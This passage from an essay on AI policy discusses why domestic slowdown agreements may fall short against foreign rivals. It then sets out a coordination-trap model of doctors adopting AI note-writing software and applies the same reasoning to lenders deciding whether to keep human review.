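Foreign rivals are also harder to deal with, because a company can train a model anywhere. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. On that view, a domestic agreement would be too short even if every American company kept it, and an international one is probably necessary.

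### When coordination failure blocks useful AI

Complementarity can also keep people from adopting AI that would benefit them. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models doctors whose hospital introduces software that writes up consultations. A doctor can reject it, use it to save time on notes, or rearrange the whole clinic around it to see more patients. Rearranging the clinic pays off only if enough colleagues do the same, because otherwise the booking system and the support staff keep to the old timetable.

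Suppose partial use of the software is worth 3 to a doctor. Rearranging the clinic is worth −3 to a doctor who does it alone, because of the disruption, but 5 when nearly everyone has done it. The first doctor to rearrange would lose 6 compared with partial use, so nobody does, although each would gain 2 if they all did. The usual statistics don't show the problem, because they count every doctor who stays at partial use as a user of the software.

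Ercole's remedies resemble those for restoring review. The hospital pays early adopters a subsidy that shrinks as others join and ends at the tipping point. It also recruits whole clinical teams instead of scattered individuals, so that a team can pass the tipping point while most of the hospital is still below it. If lenders compete locally, a regulator could likewise restore review town by town.

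In the model, doctors also have to trust the hospital. They rearrange their clinics partly because it promises them a share of the gains, but the larger the gains, the more it is tempted to keep them for itself. Ercole recommends fixing the share in a contract that doctors can verify. An industry fund that guarantees lenders' profits would likewise need to fix its guarantee in a contract that lenders can verify.

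Ercole doesn't estimate the model's values from data, so the paper shows that such a trap is possible but not how common it is. The result also isn't an argument against human review, since a doctor who rearranges a clinic can still check every note. But the same logic can apply to review. In the earlier example with shared income records, each lender earns 10 when all review and would earn 13 if all automated.

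In that industry, each lender loses 3 a year under a mandate to keep human review, so the mandate is justified only if borrowers or others gain more than the lenders lose. An expiry date would not be enough to correct a mistaken mandate, because the first lender to automate after it expired would still lose 3. The lenders would keep reviewing until a pledge, a guarantee or a subsidy got enough of them to automate together.
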